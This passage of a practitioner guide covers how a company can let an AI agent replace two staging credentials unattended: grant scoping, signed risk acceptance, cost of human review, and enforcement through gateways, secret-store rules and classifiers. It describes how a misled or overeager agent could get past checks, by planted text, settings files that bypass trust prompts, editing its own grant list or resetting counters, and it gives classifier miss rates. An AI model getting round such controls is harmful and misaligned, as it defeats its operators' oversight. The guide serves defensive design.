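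A separate area for the agent would avoid the wait. HashiCorp describes a rule in which Vault inserts the account's own ID into the path, so that each account can create and change anything in its own folder but nothing in another account's. HashiCorp prefers IDs to names because somebody else can later reuse a name. The company using the agent could also set a quota of ten entries, enforced by the tool that creates them, to stop an agent in a loop from making hundreds of database accounts.

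This is still a wildcard, since the approval covers entries that nobody has seen. It is much safer than `staging/*`, because the release team would have no reason to keep its signing key in the agent's folder. The company would have to stop other accounts from creating entries in the folder and make sure no live service reads from it. Even then, the company should treat the folder as an exception and argue for it openly. The payments key and the mail password have fixed names, so they don't need an exception.

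Labels are the hardest of the three to classify. AWS lets people attach labels, which it calls tags, to a secret, and a policy can include conditions on those tags. The company could allow its replacement tool to write any secret with the label `agent-may-replace`. AWS has separate permissions for adding and removing labels, so the company can withhold both permissions from the agent and the tool. If it doesn't, the agent may be able to label the signing key and then write it.

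If a reviewer adds the label to each secret by hand, and the label has no other meaning, the labeled secrets amount to a list of permitted entries. A new entry starts without the label, so the agent can't access it until a person adds one. The list is awkward to check because the labels are scattered across the store, and anyone who can add labels can extend the agent's access.

Defining a grant by a label that people use for other purposes has the same effect as using a wildcard. Many companies label every secret with its environment so that they can sort costs or find things. If the grant covered everything labelled `environment=staging`, the release team would add its signing key to the grant just by labelling the key correctly.

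## Recording who accepts the remaining risk

A false chat message, a fault in the replacement tool or a live key stored under a staging name could cause harm even with two named entries and tight limits. Security specialists call the risk that remains after safeguards are in place "residual risk".

Risk acceptance is a recorded decision to bear the remaining risk, made by someone with the authority to do so. The company bears the risk whether or not anyone records a decision, but if nobody does, its staff will probably have to work out who was responsible after something has gone wrong.

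### Who may accept the risk

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a detailed account of the role of the person who accepts risk in *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, a 2018 guide written mainly for federal agencies. Before a system goes into use, a senior person called the authorizing official decides whether its risk is acceptable. This person typically controls the system's budget or is responsible for the work it supports. A deputy may carry out the official's other duties, but only the official may make and sign this decision. NIST applies this process to whole systems, so a company has to scale it down to use it for a single permission.

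NIST doesn't let the authorizing official also be the system's owner, who runs and maintains the system and usually collects the evidence for the decision. At the invented company, the engineer who looks after staging is in the owner's position. The permission would save this engineer work, but if an outsider used the mail password to trick customers, the customers and the company would bear most of the loss. So the engineer should write the record, but the decision should go to the director of engineering, who holds the budget for staging and is responsible for both payments and mail. If two directors shared those responsibilities, both could sign, which NIST calls joint authorization.

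One weakness of this arrangement is that the director knows far less about staging than the engineer and may sign whatever arrives. A director who signs without reading adds no more protection than an engineer who clicks through prompts. Before signing, the director should be able to explain what an outsider could do with the mail password. In a very small firm, one person may hold every role. NIST accepts that people hold several roles as long as the roles don't conflict, but a founder who runs staging alone can't avoid a conflict. The founder can at least ask a colleague to read the record and argue against it.

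The security team is probably a poor choice to accept the remaining risk. NIST treats security officers mainly as advisers, and although they understand the threats, they don't usually run the business that benefits from the permission. A team that gets the blame for every incident and no credit for the work done also has a reason to refuse everything. The company can't leave the decision to the agent's vendor either, because NIST makes the customer of an outside service responsible for the risk of using it.

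The agent is the worst candidate to accept the remaining risk, because it can't pay for a loss and an outsider who plants text in what it reads could get it to accept the access the outsider wants. ASD's ACSC and its partners want organisations' policies to set out who is legally accountable for agents and who owns the risk. They warn that when several agents share a task, people may struggle to trace which decision caused an error. An agent may draft the record, but the engineer has to check it.

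### Who answers for agents now

Staff at larger companies disagree about who answers for an agent's actions. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 full-time employees at US firms with at least 250 staff, half in IT or security and half in development or engineering. The survey ran online from 26 May to 3 June 2026. Asked whom their company holds accountable in practice, 24% chose the leaders of the team or department, 19% the person using the agent, 17% the company's leadership, 13% the security team and 5% the agent itself. Of all respondents, 65% thought someone other than the party they named should be accountable.

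1Password has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Unified Access, a product for controlling agents' credentials, according to ITPro's *AI agents are creating new identity security risks*. It is also building a broker that ties each credential it issues to an agent and to the person who authorised that agent, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*.

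The spread of answers doesn't necessarily mean that firms lack clear rules, because one firm's rule may hold team leaders responsible and another's may hold users responsible. The 65% is stronger evidence, although it could mean that people dislike their company's rule, not that they lack one.

Jason Meller, an executive at 1Password, told Help Net Security that the 5% troubled him most, because nobody can fire or sue an agent. He would hold whoever authorised the agent's access responsible, regardless of who typed the prompts. This works only if that person also has the authority to accept the risk. Otherwise a junior engineer could click "don't ask again" and become responsible for damage that only a director could have agreed to risk.

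A smaller survey gives more direct evidence that responsibility is sometimes unclear. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, asked 228 IT and security professionals who is responsible when an agent does something unintended. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that 28% named security or IT, 25% development or engineering, and 18% business or product owners, while 15% were unsure. This survey also had a commercial sponsor. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents* reports that it was commissioned by Aembit, which sells access controls for software and agents.

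### A record for the two staging entries

An authorization decision under NIST's framework contains the decision itself, its terms and conditions, an end date or a review schedule, and any events that should trigger a review. The supporting evidence goes in a separate package. For a permission this small, the company can put everything on one page with ten fields. The details below are invented.

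| Field | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Entries | `staging/payments/api-key` and `staging/mail/smtp-password`, and no others |
| Operations | Outside office hours, the agent may start the replacement tool for each entry, at most once per working day. It may not read, delete or share either credential. In office hours a person approves each replacement. |
| Reason | Outside testers use staging, and any credential they pick up should stop working by the next working day. Waiting for a person would miss about 20 of 40 replacements a month. |
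| Alternatives rejected | The secret store has no connector for either provider. A script can't read the chat channel where teams announce test runs. The teams tried a shared calendar in October and kept forgetting to fill it in. |
| Harms | A ruined test run; staging without mail or payments until morning; an outsider who sends mail as the company or uses its test payment account; a spare key that stays active |
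| Safeguards | Each tool account can update one entry. The model neither chooses nor sees the value. The tool checks the version and cancels the old credential. |
| Remaining risk | A false chat message can ruin a test run. A fault in the tool can recur every night. Someone who takes over the tool could install a credential they know, and nobody can say how likely that is. |
| Owner | The director of engineering, by name, who signed on 1 December 2026 |
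| Expiry date | 1 March 2027, unless the owner signs again |
| Events that end it early | Real customer data enters staging; staging starts to share a mail or payment account with the live website; the tool stores a wrong value; the company changes the agent's model or the tool; the teams start using the calendar; the owner leaves the job |

The director can't weigh a remaining risk recorded only as "low", which engineers may be tempted to write. A description such as "someone who takes over the tool could install a credential they know" naturally leads the director to ask who can change the tool.

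Several of the events come from NIST's list of triggers, which includes new information about threats, significant changes to the system and a change of authorizing official. Under NIST's rules, a new official who finds the risk acceptable signs a new decision and takes over responsibility. The new official may instead change the terms of the old decision, but can't extend its end date unless the system is under continuous review. This prevents a permission from staying in force for years under the signature of someone who has left.

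The company's rule is stricter than NIST's because its events end the permission at once instead of starting a review. This is practical here because the company can go back to human approval while the director reconsiders, and at worst some replacements wait until the next day. NIST also lets an organisation omit the end date if its monitoring is good enough to keep the official informed. A newly installed agent has no record to support that, so three months is a sensible first term.

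### What human review costs and what it saves

The company rejected one more alternative, which was to have somebody on call review every write. Whether that was right depends partly on money. The following figures are all assumptions:

- The agent makes 480 writes a year (two entries, 20 working days a month, 12 months).
- One write in 1,000 stores a bad value. That makes 0.48 incidents a year at $1,000 each, or $480.
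- A compromise, in which an outsider gains access through one of these writes, costs $200,000. Its probability in any year is p.
- A review takes three minutes of a person's time at $100 an hour. For 480 writes, that is 24 hours, or $2,400 a year.
- Review prevents half of both kinds of loss.

Without review, the expected yearly loss is $480 + $200,000p. Review saves half of that:

```
saving from review = 0.5 × (480 + 200,000p) = 240 + 100,000p
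review pays when     240 + 100,000p > 2,400
                     p > 0.0216, or about 2.2%
```

A probability of 2.2% a year means roughly one compromise every 46 years. Review costs $2,400 and saves $340 if p is 0.1% or $10,240 if p is 10%, so it is worth the money only at the higher figure. The director probably can't rule out either figure, so the calculation can't show whether to pay for review until somebody settles on a value for p.

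Changing the other assumptions one at a time moves the threshold:

| Assumption changed | Review pays when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Review prevents 13.6% of losses, the share of Anthropic's testers who refused a dangerous command | 8.6% |
| Review prevents 59.6%, the share of excessive actions that people blocked in Yan's experiment | 1.8% |
| A review takes 10 minutes | 7.8% |
| A compromise costs $2 million | 0.2% |
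| One write in 100 stores a bad value | 0%, so review always at least breaks even |

The company can measure some of these. It can time a few reviews, though a call at night will probably take longer than three minutes. The rate of bad values is harder to measure. In an eight-week trial the agent would make 80 writes, and even if one in 100 were bad, there would be a 45% chance of seeing none. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below one in 100, the company would need about 300 writes without a bad value, which would take seven and a half months.

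The sum covers all 480 writes, but the permission removes review only from the half that happen after hours. Counting only those writes halves both the review cost and the losses from bad values. If the chance of a compromise also halves, the decision still depends on whether p for the full year exceeds 2.2%.

The company cannot estimate p from a comparable count, because it has never had such a compromise. The 1Password survey has almost no bearing on the risk from two staging credentials over one year. In that survey, 27% of respondents reported a security incident or breach from "non-human identities" (accounts that software uses) with too much privilege, but the figure covers every such account at a company, and the question set no time limit. If p were 27%, review would save more than 11 times its cost.

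### When nobody can estimate the probability

It's more useful for the director to work backwards and ask whether anyone can defend a value of p below 2.2% than to pick a number just to complete the calculation. If the engineer can only say that a compromise "feels unlikely", the company should try to make the answer depend less on p.

The company can do so by reducing the damage a compromise would cause. Most of the assumed $200,000 might come from fraudulent mail to customers. The company could give staging its own mail domain, which customers wouldn't recognise, and have the provider deliver only to staff addresses. It could also confirm that the payment account handles only test transactions. If these steps cut the cost of a compromise to $20,000, review would save more than it cost only if p exceeded 21.6%. If a compromise cost less than $4,320, review wouldn't be worth its cost even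 if a compromise happened every year.

ASD's ACSC and its partners tell organisations to assume, for now, that agents may behave unexpectedly. A company can follow that advice by limiting the damage an agent can do, even if it doesn't know how often agents will behave unexpectedly.

If the company can't reduce the damage, it should keep human approval. Review costs a known $2,400 a year, or somewhat more with night calls, while the loss it might prevent is large and uncertain. The director should also consider more than the average loss, because a 1% chance of losing $200,000 averages $2,000 a year, but a small firm might not survive losing $200,000 in one year. In NIST's framework, the head of the organisation sets its risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it is willing to bear, before officials decide on particular systems. The company's director needs a similar limit, such as the largest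 single loss the board would tolerate from a test system.

The $200,000 may also leave out losses to other people. NIST has officials consider the risk to individuals and other organisations as well as to their own organisation. If a customer sends money to a fraudster after reading a message from the company's address, that loss belongs in the estimate even if the company never has to repay it.

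### Risks that the director may not accept

The director can accept a loss on the company's behalf but can't waive a duty that the company owes to someone else. If the payment provider's contract requires a named employee to approve every new key, the agent must not replace the payments key unattended, however small p is, unless the provider agrees to change the contract. The same goes for a law or regulation that requires human approval. The company should check for such rules before anyone fills in the record, since no safeguard or cost calculation justifies breaking them.

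A higher authority in the same organisation can also take the decision away from the director. NIST notes that laws, regulations or policies may impose a set of controls, and that whoever issues the set may restrict local changes to it. If the company's security policy requires a person to approve every change to a secret, the director needs an exception from the policy's owner, because a record signed by the director alone would not make unapproved changes comply with the policy.

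Accepting some risks requires another person's agreement. If staging held real customer records, for instance, the decision would also have to consider privacy. For systems that process personal information, NIST calls for a senior privacy official to review and approve the evidence before an authorizing official renews a decision.

If everyone with the authority to accept the risk refuses, the company shouldn't look further down the hierarchy for somebody willing to sign. When an official finds a risk unacceptable and nobody can reduce it immediately, NIST requires the organisation to keep the system out of use, or to halt it if it is already running. For the two staging entries, the equivalent is to leave human approval on.

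### Whether the record is only paperwork

Engineers often regard records of risk acceptance as forms that people fill in once and never open again, and they're right about many of them. If the director signs the same text for every permission and the text doesn't affect the settings, the record may protect the person who filed it but protects nobody else.

A useful test of each field is to ask what somebody would have to do differently if it changed. If the director removes the mail password from the entries, an engineer has to remove the rule for it from Vault. If the permitted operations change, someone has to change the tool or its account. The scheduler stops issuing identities for the job on the expiry date, and a person or a program has to watch for each event that ends the permission early. The engineer on call has to ask the named owner before letting the agent resume.

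The other fields affect people's decisions rather than settings. The director may refuse to sign after reading the harms and the remaining risk. If something goes wrong later, investigators can see from the list of harms that they should look for a spare key even when staging is running normally. The alternatives help the company notice when the permission is no longer needed, as would happen once the teams start using the calendar. The company should delete any field it adds to these ten that affects neither a setting nor a decision.

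NIST also lets an authorizing official rescind a decision when the system's owner breaks its conditions, for example by failing to maintain effective monitoring. At the invented company, an engineer who stops checking the tool's results could therefore lose the permission even if every write has succeeded.

A network administrator in the 1Password survey described an agent at a mid-sized company that had been using an expired credential. Nobody knew until it caused a major outage, and staff took a long time to trace it because they had almost no audit trail for accounts that software used. Atwell gives only the administrator's brief account, so it isn't clear what would have prevented the outage. But a one-page record with the credential's name, its expiry date and the person responsible would have given staff a place to start looking for the cause.

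## Enforcing the permission when the agent writes

A program has to enforce the permission, because the director's signature alone can't block a write. When the agent tries to replace the payments key at nine in the evening, the program must compare that write with the signed record and refuse it if it isn't covered. The company could run this check in four places, which differ most in what happens after an outsider has misled the agent.

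### Four places for the check

The easiest control to write is an instruction to the model, such as "Replace only the two staging credentials, and only in the evening." The model also has more information than any later check. It has read the chat channel, so it can work out that a test run will end at half past eight. But text that it reads later can lead it to disregard the instruction, and no other program checks whether it complied.

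Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, compared several kinds of check in a toy test with seven hostile or ambiguous tasks. They assumed that the agent would act against the user. With an instruction as the only safeguard, all seven tasks ended in an unsafe action. Hiding the tools that the user's request didn't call for reduced the number to two, and checking the contents of every call reduced it to none. The test shows that an instruction offers little protection once an agent has been misled, but it can't show how often an attacker would mislead one.

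The harness can check the tool's name and arguments, but it may miss some of what a shell command does. Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Vibe Code, warns that the check on shell tools covers only the file paths written in a command. The check misses any path that a script builds as it runs. A harness also cannot control calls that reach the store by another route, as with the broad Vault token described earlier.

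A gateway is a separate program that runs between the agent and the store, under an account the agent can't use. It can check who is making the request, the exact call, the time and every earlier write, so it can enforce a limit such as one replacement a day. It still blocks forbidden writes even if an outsider controls the agent. This works only if the agent has no other way to reach the store.

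The store checks every request, whichever route it took, but has little information for judging it. For example, Vault will stop the payments tool's account from changing the live key, but it will accept a permitted write in the middle of a test run, or the twentieth permitted write in an hour.

| Place | What it can take into account | Who can change it | If an outsider misleads the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
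| Instructions to the model | Everything the model has read | Whoever writes the prompt and, in effect, anyone whose text the model reads | The check may vanish |
| Harness settings | The tool, its arguments and sometimes the conversation | The user, an administrator and, in some products, files in the project | It holds for calls through this harness |
| Gateway | The account, the exact call, the time and earlier writes | Whoever runs the gateway | It holds if there is no way around it |
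| Secret store | The account, the entry, the operation and the version | The store's administrators | It holds on every route, but accepts any write the account may make |

The company should use more than one of these. Vault's rules set the outer limit. The scheduler makes a good gateway because it already issues the 15-minute identity that the replacement tool needs to log in to Vault. The agent's instructions still matter because no other check can determine whether staging is free.

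### The decision, step by step

When the agent asks to start a replacement tool, the scheduler works out which account is asking, which operation the tool performs and which entry it changes. It then runs this procedure:

```
decide(account, request):
    call = one exact copy of the request
    if a denial matches call:                    refuse
    grant = the grant with this account, this operation
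            and this full entry name
    if there is no such grant:                   refuse
    if the grant has expired:                    refuse
    if it is office hours, or the entry has
       already had today's write:                ask a person about call;

refuse unless they approve
    mark today's write as used
    log the call and the grant;                  if logging fails, refuse
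    carry out call
    log the result

refuse: log the call and the reason, then stop
```

The code reaches the write only if the request passes every check above it. An unknown account, a missing grants file or a crash before the write all result in a refusal, and at worst the company misses one day's credential replacement.

Denials take precedence over grants so that someone can stop a write without finding and editing the grant that allows it. Suppose the payment provider reports a break-in and the security team wants the payments key left unchanged until it has finished investigating. The team adds one denial, and the grant has no effect while that denial is in place.

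The scheduler has to check that the day's write is unused and mark it as used in a single step. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could both go through. The scheduler marks the write as used before it happens, so a failed replacement still uses up the day's chance. This is deliberate, because a tool that kept retrying could accumulate spare keys.

Here is how the procedure would treat some requests from the staging agent's account.

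| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace `staging/payments/api-key` at 20:40 | Allowed, as the day's first write to that entry |
| Replace it again at 20:55 | The scheduler asks the engineer on call, gets no answer and refuses |
| Replace `live/payments/api-key` | Refused, because no grant names that entry |
| Delete `staging/mail/smtp-password` | Refused, because the grant covers only replacement |
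| Replace `staging/mail/smtp-password` on 2 March 2027 | Refused, because the grant has expired |

The agent's own tools can't make the third and fourth requests, but a faulty update to those tools might change that. For the second request, AWS recommends setting a time limit on every request for approval and sending it to another reviewer if the first doesn't answer. If nobody answers in time, the safe fallback is typically to block the operation.

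The log should record the account, the entry, the grant and the result, but never the credential. The program that decides whether to allow the write should also write the log, since a misled agent could leave things out. *Agent Authenticator* proposes a separate program that records each action it authorises or refuses. It signs each record with a key the agent can't use and links the record to the previous one. An administrator could still switch the program off, but that would leave a visible gap in the records.

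### Why the checked call must be the executed call

Suppose the scheduler reads the entry's name from a request file, approves it, and then starts a tool that reads the file again. Anyone who can change the file between the two reads can get approval for one write and carry out another. A request could also contain the field "entry" twice. If the scheduler reads the first value and the tool reads the last, the scheduler checks one entry and the tool writes to another. The first line of the procedure prevents both faults, provided every later step uses the scheduler's copy.

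The gap is longer when a person approves, because minutes or hours may pass before the write. The usual remedy is to attach the approval to a hash, the kind of digital fingerprint that the UT Austin slides describe. In *Agent Authenticator*, the approver receives a summary of one action on their own device and signs a hash of it. The hash also covers a single-use number from the service, so nobody can reuse the approval or apply it to a different action. The design has no full implementation yet. The gateway beneath Zhu and Wang's system similarly estimates the effect of a risky action, such as deleting record 123, and stores a hash. If the request later changes to record 124, the hash no longer matches.

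OWASP, a volunteer organisation known for its guidance on software security, has begun to turn such practices into requirements that auditors can test. Version 1.0 of its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* has 191 requirements at three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, and OWASP suggests at least level 2 for most systems in live use. Requirement C9.4.3, in the chapter on agents, concerns credential writes directly: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." A company that follows it will have more routine replacements to approve or automate.

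*The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026), a blog post about the text as it stood in April, reports that section 9.2 requires a cryptographic link between each approval of a high-impact action and the action's exact parameters. This would prevent an approval from being reused or applied to a different action. The post also says that section 9.1 requires limits on how much an agent may do and automatic cut-offs when it exceeds them. OWASP has since renamed the chapter, so a company should check the wording and numbering in version 1.0 before citing either requirement.

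For the two staging entries, the scheduler should record a hash of the approved code as well as a hash of the call, and refuse to start any other version of the code. Their tools take no arguments, so what a call does depends entirely on the tool's code. If somebody changes that code after the director signs, the hash of the call will still match.

### Who can change the rule

An agent that can edit the rule can approve its own writes in two steps. It first adds an entry to the list of grants, which may look like any other file edit. It then makes a write that the list now permits, so nothing in the log of that write would look wrong.

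Outsiders can do the same through files the agent loads. *Agent Authenticator* documents flaws in coding agents from 2025 and 2026 that let settings files in a code repository bypass the prompt asking whether to trust the repository. The controls ran inside the agent, so the repository's contents could disable them. Mistral's Vibe Code lets a project carry its own configuration, including tool permissions, but loads it only from folders the user has marked as trusted. The trust prompt lists the files without analysing them, so the user has to read them. The default mode also approves file edits automatically, so a company should make sure the agent can't edit the project's configuration.

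A sound arrangement lets less trusted people and programs tighten a rule but never loosen it. *Approvals and safety*, from the company Harness, describes a server through which agents operate the company's software-delivery tools. Whoever deploys the server sets the level of risk below which actions need no approval. A single session can use a stricter level but not a looser one. Zhu and Wang's system has the same property, since a model error can hide a tool that the agent should have but can't reveal one that the standing policy withholds.

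Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which looks after cloud systems, is looser. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* explains that only an administrator can write "deny" and "ask" rules, but any user can add an "allow" rule for one conversation. The agent checks "deny" rules first, then "allow" rules, then "ask" rules, so a user's "allow" overrides an administrator's "ask". Microsoft intends this for tools that the user has already validated, but it also lets a user in a hurry remove the approval step for credential writes.

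The company also has to protect everything the rule depends on. An agent that can reset the day's counter, change the scheduler's clock or rewrite the replacement tool can get around the rule without changing the list of grants. All of these should belong to an account the agent can't use.

### Rules and classifiers

The procedure above uses fixed rules to compare names, dates and counts. It gives the same answer for the same inputs, and a reviewer can read the rules beforehand. The alternative is to have another model judge each action. That model can detect a dangerous action that nobody thought to forbid, but it will sometimes be wrong, and nobody can list its errors in advance.

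Anthropic's auto mode is the best-documented example. Its classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. The second runs only if the first flags the action, and it reasons at length before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow an action. It also removes the results of tool calls, which is where planted instructions usually arrive.

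Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work, 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% is the most relevant figure for a credential write by a well-meaning agent, and it rests on very few cases. It corresponds to about nine misses in 52. A standard 95% interval for nine in 52, by Wilson's method, is wide:

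```
p = 9/52 = 17.3%     n = 52     z = 1.96

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)                      = 19.6%
margin = z × √( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) / (1 + z²/n)       = 10.2 points

interval: 9.4% to 29.7%
```

So the classifier might miss anywhere from one in 11 overeager actions to nearly one in three. This range assumes the 52 actions are typical. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. The artificial thefts give a narrower range, about 4% to 7%, but only for attacks like the ones Anthropic generated.

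A forbidden write is more likely to get past the classifier if the agent can keep trying. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and may try another way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and turns to the user. If a misled agent made three different attempts at a forbidden write, and each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, there would be a 43% chance that at least one succeeded. The real chance is probably lower, because a classifier that blocks one version will tend to block similar ones.

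In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it sometimes treated a remark like "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. It also treated a user's earlier approval of a similar action as permission for a new one. This makes the classifier a poor fit for standing grants, which depend on what an earlier approval covers. Comparing full entry names rules out this error.

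AWS takes a firmer position, based on different reasoning. It warns against relying on a language model to classify an action's risk if the model reads the same untrusted content as the request, because an attacker could write text that makes the request look harmless. AWS wants fixed logic to determine the outcome, based on the type of action, the resource, and signals such as the time of day or an unusual number of requests. A model's risk assessment may be one input, but the fixed logic must check it again.

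Anthropic's design answers part of this objection, since its classifier never receives the web page or ticket that misled the agent. But the classifier doesn't receive the announcement of a test run at the invented company either, because that reaches the agent as the result of a tool call, so it can't catch a false one.

The rule should therefore decide whether the agent may write to the two staging entries, and a classifier is useful only if it can add a refusal. The agent makes about 240 writes a year after hours. At Anthropic's error rate for ordinary actions, the classifier would wrongly block about one of them. The first stage alone would wrongly block about 20, which may still be acceptable for a job that can wait a day, and it missed far fewer dangerous actions than the full classifier. But these estimates use error rates from everyday coding. Auto mode blocks writes to secret managers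 by default, so the company would first have to describe the permitted replacement to the classifier, and the error rate with that description has not been measured.

The classifier might never check an edit to a local credential file. Anthropic says auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without this check, because developers can review them through version control. That reason doesn't hold for a `.env` file, which teams usually keep out of version control because it holds secrets. Vibe Code asks before a tool reads or edits a `.env` file, unless the user has put the file's path on the tool's list of allowed paths.

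### Working out permission from each request

A fixed list suits an agent that does the same job every night, but an agent that takes varied requests needs broad permissions, most of which are irrelevant to any one request. Zhu and Wang designed their system for this second case. It turns each request into an "intent certificate", a short-lived record of the kinds of action the request justifies, the resources it covers and the largest effect it allows.

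Only the user's own message can justify an action. If the certificate is accurate, an attachment that contains the words "export all records" can't add exporting to it. The gateway hides tools that the certificate doesn't cover. When the agent proposes a call, the gateway applies the organisation's standing policy, checks that the certificate is valid, and then compares the call's likely effect with the certificate's limits. If the call doesn't fit, the gateway refuses it or asks the user to clarify. A call that fits may still become only a draft, which waits for a person.

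Zhu and Wang ran 34 invented tasks three times on each of three open-weight models (GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-Next-80B), for a total of 306 trials. In the 198 trials with a hostile or ambiguous task, the agent completed no unsafe action. But the gateway accepted 40 drafts that went beyond the request. A person would have to catch each of those drafts, and results from Anthropic's paid testers suggest that many reviewers would miss them.

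Enforcing the permission made the agents much less useful. None of the 108 trials with a legitimate task finished without a person's review, and only 36 produced a draft. Most of the other failures were malformed calls (67 trials) rather than refusals on security grounds, so models that fill in tool arguments more reliably might do much better. Response times also varied, and one in 20 trials with the slowest model took about 50 seconds or longer.

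The certificate was the weak point. In a separate test, the models identified the right kind of action, such as an update, in 73% to 85% of cases, but the right resource in only 18% to 58%. Zhu and Wang calculated that stricter checks on resources and amounts would have rejected all 40 bad drafts but also cut the useful drafts from 36 to 15. They wrote those checks after studying the failures, so the checks would probably do worse on new cases.

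It isn't clear how much the certificates contributed to the record of no unsafe actions, because Zhu and Wang didn't run the same models without them. In another test, with 176 scripted cases, the underlying gateway completed no unsafe actions even without certificates, because it turned risky writes into drafts. The certificates in that test hid unneeded tools and stopped bad drafts, and they did so in every case when Zhu and Wang wrote the certificates themselves.

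That last result favours the company's approach. Its grant is in effect a certificate that a person wrote, and it names the resource in full, which is the part the models most often got wrong. A job that runs from a timer also has no new message to interpret each evening.

### What three products do when nobody is there

Products differ most when an action needs approval and nobody can give it. The table gives the documented behaviour of three of them.

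| Product | With a person present | With nobody present | How to permit more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Vibe Code | By default, file edits go ahead, but shell commands and other sensitive tools need approval | Any call that needs approval fails | A setting that approves everything, which an administrator can disable |
| Harness MCP Server | By default, every change needs approval if the client can show a prompt | If the client can't show a prompt, creating, updating and executing go ahead, and only deletion fails | A risk threshold for the whole deployment |
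| Azure SRE Agent | In Review mode, tools marked for approval wait for it, and unmarked tools run | In Autonomous mode, tools marked for approval run too | An "allow" rule, which any user can add for one conversation |

Suppose the mail login fails at two in the morning, and the agent tries to create an extra credential through a tool that normally needs approval. Vibe Code would refuse the call. Its optional smart-approve mode would also refuse if the classifier judged the call risky. Mistral stresses that smart approve is "a classifier, not a sandbox", because a call it wrongly judges safe runs with the user's full access. For work with sensitive credentials, Mistral recommends asking for approval of every call or using an isolated environment.

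The other two products could let the new credential through. Harness opens its documentation by saying that the server stops an operation if it can't get confirmation, but the exception for clients without prompts contradicts this. The distinction the exception makes between operations is also wrong for credentials, because overwriting a working key can do as much damage as deleting it, and creating a spare one is harder to notice than either. A company can switch this server to read-only if it doesn't need the agent to make changes through it.

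In Azure SRE Agent, an "ask" rule doesn't stop unattended work, because Autonomous mode approves the request on the user's behalf. To block an action or make it wait for a person, an administrator has to use a "deny" rule or a hook, which is a custom check that runs before the other rules. If a hook returns "ask", the agent waits for a user in either mode. Refusing by default also requires a hook, because denials take precedence, so an administrator can't deny everything and then allow two tools. A hook that returns "allow" overrides even an administrator's "deny" rule, but only administrators can create hooks, and Microsoft logs every override.

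No user is available to step in during an unattended run, so Claude Code's auto mode ends the process once the agent reaches the limit on refused actions. This could be harmful if the agent was replacing a key itself, because the provider might have issued a new key that the agent hadn't yet stored. The company's replacement tool avoids this by running as a separate process, so it can finish the replacement or cancel the new key after the agent has stopped.

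## Testing, monitoring and withdrawing the permission

Harness's documentation contradicts itself about whether an unconfirmed write goes ahead, and the company's own setup could also differ from what the director signed, so somebody has to try the writes, including the ones that should fail. Because some of these writes would do real harm if they succeeded, the company should run the tests on a copy of the scheduler, with a separate Vault and test accounts at both providers.

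The scheduler and Vault apply fixed rules, so the same request should get the same answer. One test of each case is enough until somebody changes something. The agent may respond to the same chat message with different actions, so it needs many trials.

### Tests of the rule

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Replace `staging/payments/api-key` in the evening | The new key works and the provider rejects the old one |
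| Replace `staging/payments/db-password`, which is no longer on the list | Refused |
| Replace `staging/payments/api-key-live`, which has a similar name | Refused |
| Replace an entry that a colleague created under `staging/` after the grant began | Refused |
| Change the Vault policy so that the tool's account may read the payments key | Refused |
| Replace the mail password one minute before the grant expires, and again on a fresh copy one minute after | Allowed before, refused after |

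The expiry test needs a scheduler whose clock the testers can set. It also requires deciding whether "1 March 2027" means the start or the end of that day, which the record does not specify.

A failed write is evidence that the permissions work only if the permissions caused the failure. *Azure Key Vault, Terraform, and the Control Plane/Data Plane Difference* (Wilson, 2026) describes setting up a vault in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and then failing to write a secret to it. Managing the vault and writing secrets go through separate interfaces, so Wilson had to check both that the account could write secrets and that the machine could reach the vault over the network. If the invented company's test machine can't reach Vault, every forbidden write will fail and the test will appear to pass, even if the permissions are wrong. The testers should make a permitted write from the same machine just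 before the forbidden ones, and check that each forbidden write fails with a permission error.

The policy change also needs its own test. Microsoft warns that Azure Key Vault's older permission system carries a risk of privilege escalation, in which an account gains more access than intended.

The testers should send each forbidden write through the scheduler, and then straight to Vault under the replacement tool's account. If they test only the scheduler, its refusals could hide a Vault policy that allows too much.

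Testers should also check what a refused request did before the refusal. *Day 19｜Microsoft Foundry 的 AI Agent 攻防實戰* (大魔術熊貓工程師, 2026), part of a practitioner's series on securing agents, sets the rule that a refused request must cause no reads of the secret store. A program that reads the secret breaks this rule even if it then discards it. For the payments key, testers should also confirm that the provider issued no new key.

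The same post describes a simulated replacement that only appears to succeed, because a running program still uses the old value. The company's test of the permitted write should therefore include a real test payment with the new key and an attempt to log in with the old one.

Unlike the other rule tests, the test of whether the scheduler catches two simultaneous requests for the same entry needs repeating, because the result can depend on tiny differences in timing. The testers should send several hundred such pairs.

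### How many trials the agent needs

In a trial of the agent, testers give it an evening's worth of chat messages and watch what it does. The agent fails if it starts a replacement during a test run, or if it tries any write outside the grant, even one that the scheduler blocks. The testers should count missed free slots separately, because a missed slot only delays the replacement by a day.

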